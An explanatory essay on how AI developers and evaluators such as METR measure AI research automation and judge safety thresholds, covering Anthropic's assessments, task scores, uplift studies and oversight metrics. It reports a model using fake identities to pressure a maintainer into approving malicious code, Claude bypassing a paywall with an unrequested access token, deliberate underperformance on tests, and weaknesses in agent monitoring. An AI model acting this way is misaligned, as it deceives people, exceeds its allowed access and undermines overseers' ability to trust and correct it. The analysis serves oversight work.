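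Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Task-level measures make up much of the public evidence, but METR used them only to compare rates of progress. It did not add up tasks to estimate how much of the research could be done by AI, and it was uncertain how benchmark progress related to wider real-world ability. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Most of the evidence METR found most informative remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the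 benchmarks influenced its overall judgment.

Anthropic's position changed within days. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in a stock market filing on November 2, the company warned that it might be about to meet its threshold and that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred. On November 6 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argued that the company already seemed to have met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on November 9 Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Zinner reports, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

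The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading. Anthropic did not need a model to pass a final task before deciding that the model had crossed the line.

### When a failed task rules out danger

A low score is most reassuring when the danger can't happen unless the AI can do the task. Full substitution, by definition, requires AI to do every essential part of the research, so if Claude can't choose worthwhile experiments, it can't replace the people who do. The same failure is only weak evidence that AI can't double the pace of progress, because people can keep choosing experiments while AI does everything else faster. The failure is also irrelevant to some kinds of sabotage, since an agent can slip a harmful filter into a data pipeline without choosing an experiment.

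Before treating a failed task as a barrier, an evaluator should look for other ways the model could reach the same goal. According to Anthropic, in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Suppose an earlier test had shown that the model could not hide malicious code from a careful reviewer. That result would not have ruled out pressuring the reviewer into approving the code.

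Someone else may also supply the missing part. An agent that cannot break into an administrator's account no longer needs to once an engineer pastes the password into a shared file. Another model could likewise supply a missing skill.

The failure must also be genuine. A model might underperform on purpose, or fail only because the evaluator gave it poor tools. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

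Finally, failing most of the time may not be enough. If an agent succeeds in 2 percent of independent attempts and can try 200 times without anyone stopping it, its chance of succeeding at least once is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

A 2 percent success rate would be reassuring only if the first failed attempt raised an alarm.

These checks set a limit on how much reassurance a failed task can give. Let $D$ be the danger, $A$ the event that the AI can do the supposedly necessary task, and $R$ the event that the danger arises by a route that doesn't need it. Then

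$$P(D) \leq P(A) + P(R)$$

If extensive testing puts $P(A)$ at 1 percent but the evaluator sees a 10 percent chance of another route, the limit is 11 percent. Testing the same task another thousand times can lower that limit by at most one percentage point. The evaluator would learn more by looking for other routes.

### What else a task score can support

Task scores track change well as long as the tasks and the conditions stay the same. If successive models complete 35, 50 and 65 of 100 research tasks, they have clearly improved, even if nobody knows how much of a researcher's job 65 tasks represent. Scores become less informative near the maximum. Scores of 95, 99 and 100 might look like a slowdown even when the models are improving faster than ever. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so even AECI may need harder tests to keep tracking change.

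A list of grades also shows where people are still involved. If safety testing of new models moves from "collaborates" to "leads" in one month, the company knows that its staff have started approving safety tests they used to design in detail. It can then plant faults in those tests first to see whether the staff notice. An overall figure for acceleration could not show which team to check.

### What it cannot support

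Low scores on individual tasks don't rule out danger from the work as a whole, because research can speed up a great deal while people remain involved in every part of it. Anthropic's August index showed no full autonomy, yet METR estimates that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October.

High grades can be equally misleading about safety. In another case that Bot Mutiny describes, Claude was working on an internal statistics project when, without being asked, it requested an access token and got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia. Anthropic says that Claude reached only aggregate counts, not voters' records. These actions would not lower a grade for the statistics, and might raise it because they made the data more complete.

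Some dangers do not depend on how well the AI does any task. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations ran for eleven months without the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, a failure Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The same model with the same scores was more dangerous in those conversations because a safeguard was missing. To find such a gap, someone has to inspect how the company uses the model.

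### Choosing evidence that could change the decision

An evaluator should first write down the exact decision, such as whether to let a new model run training experiments without approval, and the ways in which this could go wrong. The next question is how likely each possible test result would be if the danger were real and if it were not. Bayes' rule connects these to the conclusion:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\bar{D} \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\bar{D})} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \bar{D})}$$

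Here $E$ is the result, $D$ means that the danger is real and $\bar{D}$ means that it isn't. Suppose the evaluator initially sees a 20 percent chance that a model could replace the research staff, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then attempts 20 research projects and finishes at most two. The evaluator had judged that a result this poor would occur 10 percent of the time if the model could replace the staff and 80 percent of the time if it couldn't. The odds fall to 1 to 32, or a chance of about 3 percent.

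Estimating the probabilities takes judgment, but it shows when evidence is useless. A model that could replace the staff would pass a saturated test, but so would many that couldn't, so a pass barely changes the odds. The lowest box in Anthropic's February survey had a similar defect, because an employee would tick it whether they thought the chance was 5 percent or 45 percent. Writing down the probabilities in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

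Task scores are usually the cheapest of five kinds of evidence, each of which has different weaknesses. An evaluator can repeat the tests for every new model, including those a company never releases, and the scores can reveal a new skill before anyone relies on it. They fail when models already score near the maximum, when the model cheats, or when the task list leaves out the work that matters.

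Whole-project trials also test whether a model can integrate its work, recover from mistakes and choose what to do next, and models have generally done worse on them than on separate tasks. These trials need expert graders and sometimes weeks of computing, so an evaluator can run only a few, and the results are noisy. The results can also mislead if the evaluator picks projects that are easy to grade, or gives the model a plan that it would have to invent in real work.

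Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, ideally by assigning them at random. They can detect danger from AI that makes a team much faster but can do little alone. They take more time to run as AI improves, because a task that takes one day with AI might take a participant five days without it. Participants may avoid submitting such tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a developer who took part in METR's 2025 trial reports holding back daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The developer also didn't submit large, open-ended tasks, although AI might have saved more time on them.

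A survey is cheaper but easier to misread. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and about value to themselves, their team or their leaders. Speed can overstate the gain when much of the extra work has little value. An evaluator also has to compare the answer with the right threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress may take a tenfold uplift in research labour, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. By that estimate, a measured twofold uplift would fall well short of doubling progress.

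Intervention records show what happens in everyday use and are easy to collect once a company keeps logs. In a passage that the website Ftrain quotes, Anthropic contrasts its own records with METR's time horizons, which measure what a model can do without human interaction or real-world consequences. In practice, Claude pauses to ask questions and people interrupt it. METR had estimated that an earlier Claude model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while 99.9% of Claude's uninterrupted turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon counts human working time. Intervention records become unreliable when people stop paying attention, because an engineer who never corrects an agent may have a reliable agent or may have stopped reading its work.

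### Measuring the organization

The fifth kind of evidence describes the company as a whole. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. Their lead author works at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. Some of the metrics are tests and surveys like those above, but others track money, people and decisions:

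| Metric | What it could reveal | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has a say in matters such as releasing a model | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have moved from doing research to checking it | Low to moderate |
| What AI systems have permission to do | How much harm a faulty or misaligned agent could cause | Low |
| Headcount, use of computing power, and capital's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing research labour | Fairly low |
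| Incidents in which AI subverts its instructions or controls | Whether agents act against their overseers | Moderate |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many defects people missed | High |

Chan and colleagues are most concerned about what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company should carefully review 1,000 AI-written changes a week and reviews 900. A year later, it should review 3,000 and reviews 1,200. Its staff are doing a third more oversight, but the gap has grown from 100 changes to 1,800. If the company reported only the number of reviews, it would appear to have improved.

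These metrics can also mislead. Headcount may fall because of a hiring freeze, and capital's share of spending may rise because chips have become more expensive. An incident count may rise because monitoring has improved. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, for example, that is more worrying than either change alone. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing totals for the whole industry. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources.

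### When the evidence disagrees

The table gives examples of results that should change a decision about letting a model work with less supervision:

| Evidence | A reason to tighten control | A reason to allow more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Task scores | The model passes a task that the safety argument assumed it would fail | The model genuinely fails a task that every known route to harm requires |
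| Whole-project trials | It completes most unfamiliar projects alone but breaks constraints along the way | It respects the constraints even when breaking them would help |
| Uplift studies | Progress speeds up faster than the company can expand its checks | Any speed-up is small enough for the existing checks to keep pace |
| Intervention records | People step in less often and miss more planted faults | People step in less often and still catch nearly all planted faults |
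| Organization-level metrics | The oversight gap widens | The gap narrows while AI does more of the work |

Averaging the five results would hide the most useful differences between them. Suppose a model fails most whole projects in the trials, but researchers in the uplift study make three times as much progress with it. The trials are evidence that the model can't fully replace researchers, while the uplift study suggests that the company should prepare for faster progress. If one known route to serious harm remains open, the company should keep the restriction on that route, even if the other results are reassuring.

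Agreement between a Claude judge and the staff who check its grades can also mislead, because both may rely on the same faulty notes. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI R&D is highly automated, AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Assessments should therefore include at least one important source of evidence that the model cannot manipulate, such as projects that outside experts grade by hand.

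Monitoring logs do not automatically qualify. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

Evidence also has to arrive in time. A company that waits until just before public release to test a model may already have used it for months to build the next one. Testing each model before most employees get access would give an earlier warning. The company can then use slower evidence, such as an uplift study, to decide whether to extend that access.

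### Testing whether task scores predict the whole

This would be easier if evaluators knew how well task scores predict results on whole projects. They can test this on projects that a company has to do anyway. Before the AI starts, the evaluator breaks each project into tasks, tests the AI on each task separately, and uses a stated rule to predict the AI's chance of completing the whole project. The AI then attempts the project, and experts who have not seen the prediction judge the result.

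Suppose the task scores predict an 80 percent chance of success on each of 40 projects, but the AI completes only 20. If the predictions were right and the projects independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} \approx 0.063$$

The shortfall of 30 percentage points is almost five times as large, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain it. An evaluator should also compare the task scores with a simpler predictor, such as how long each project would take a person. If the simpler predictor does as well, the detailed task list has added little.

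A second experiment could show why the predictions fail. The evaluator gives the AI some projects in which experts have already completed the separate parts, and has experts assemble parts that the AI produced. The results might look like this:

| | AI assembles the parts | Experts assemble the parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the parts | 30% succeed | 65% succeed |
| Experts made the parts | 40% succeed | 90% succeed |

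In these invented figures, giving the AI better parts raises its success rate by 10 points, while having experts assemble the AI's own parts raises it by 35. Integration would then be the main obstacle, and further progress on separate tasks would improve whole projects only slightly. The 2026 review of O\*NET proposed a similar comparison between ratings of parts and wholes, but an experiment with real projects would not depend on anyone's opinion of how the parts fit together.

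The evaluator should settle the prediction rule on one model and test it unchanged on the next. A rule that fits today's models may fail once a new model learns to integrate its own work. For a safety decision, predicting 20 percent success when the model achieves 60 is much worse than overestimating by the same amount.

The same method could work for a whole company. Anthropic could use its monthly automation grades to predict how fast its models will improve over the next six months, seal the prediction, and let METR compare it with the outcome. One company would supply only two results a year, so other developers would have to publish comparable grades before anyone could learn much.
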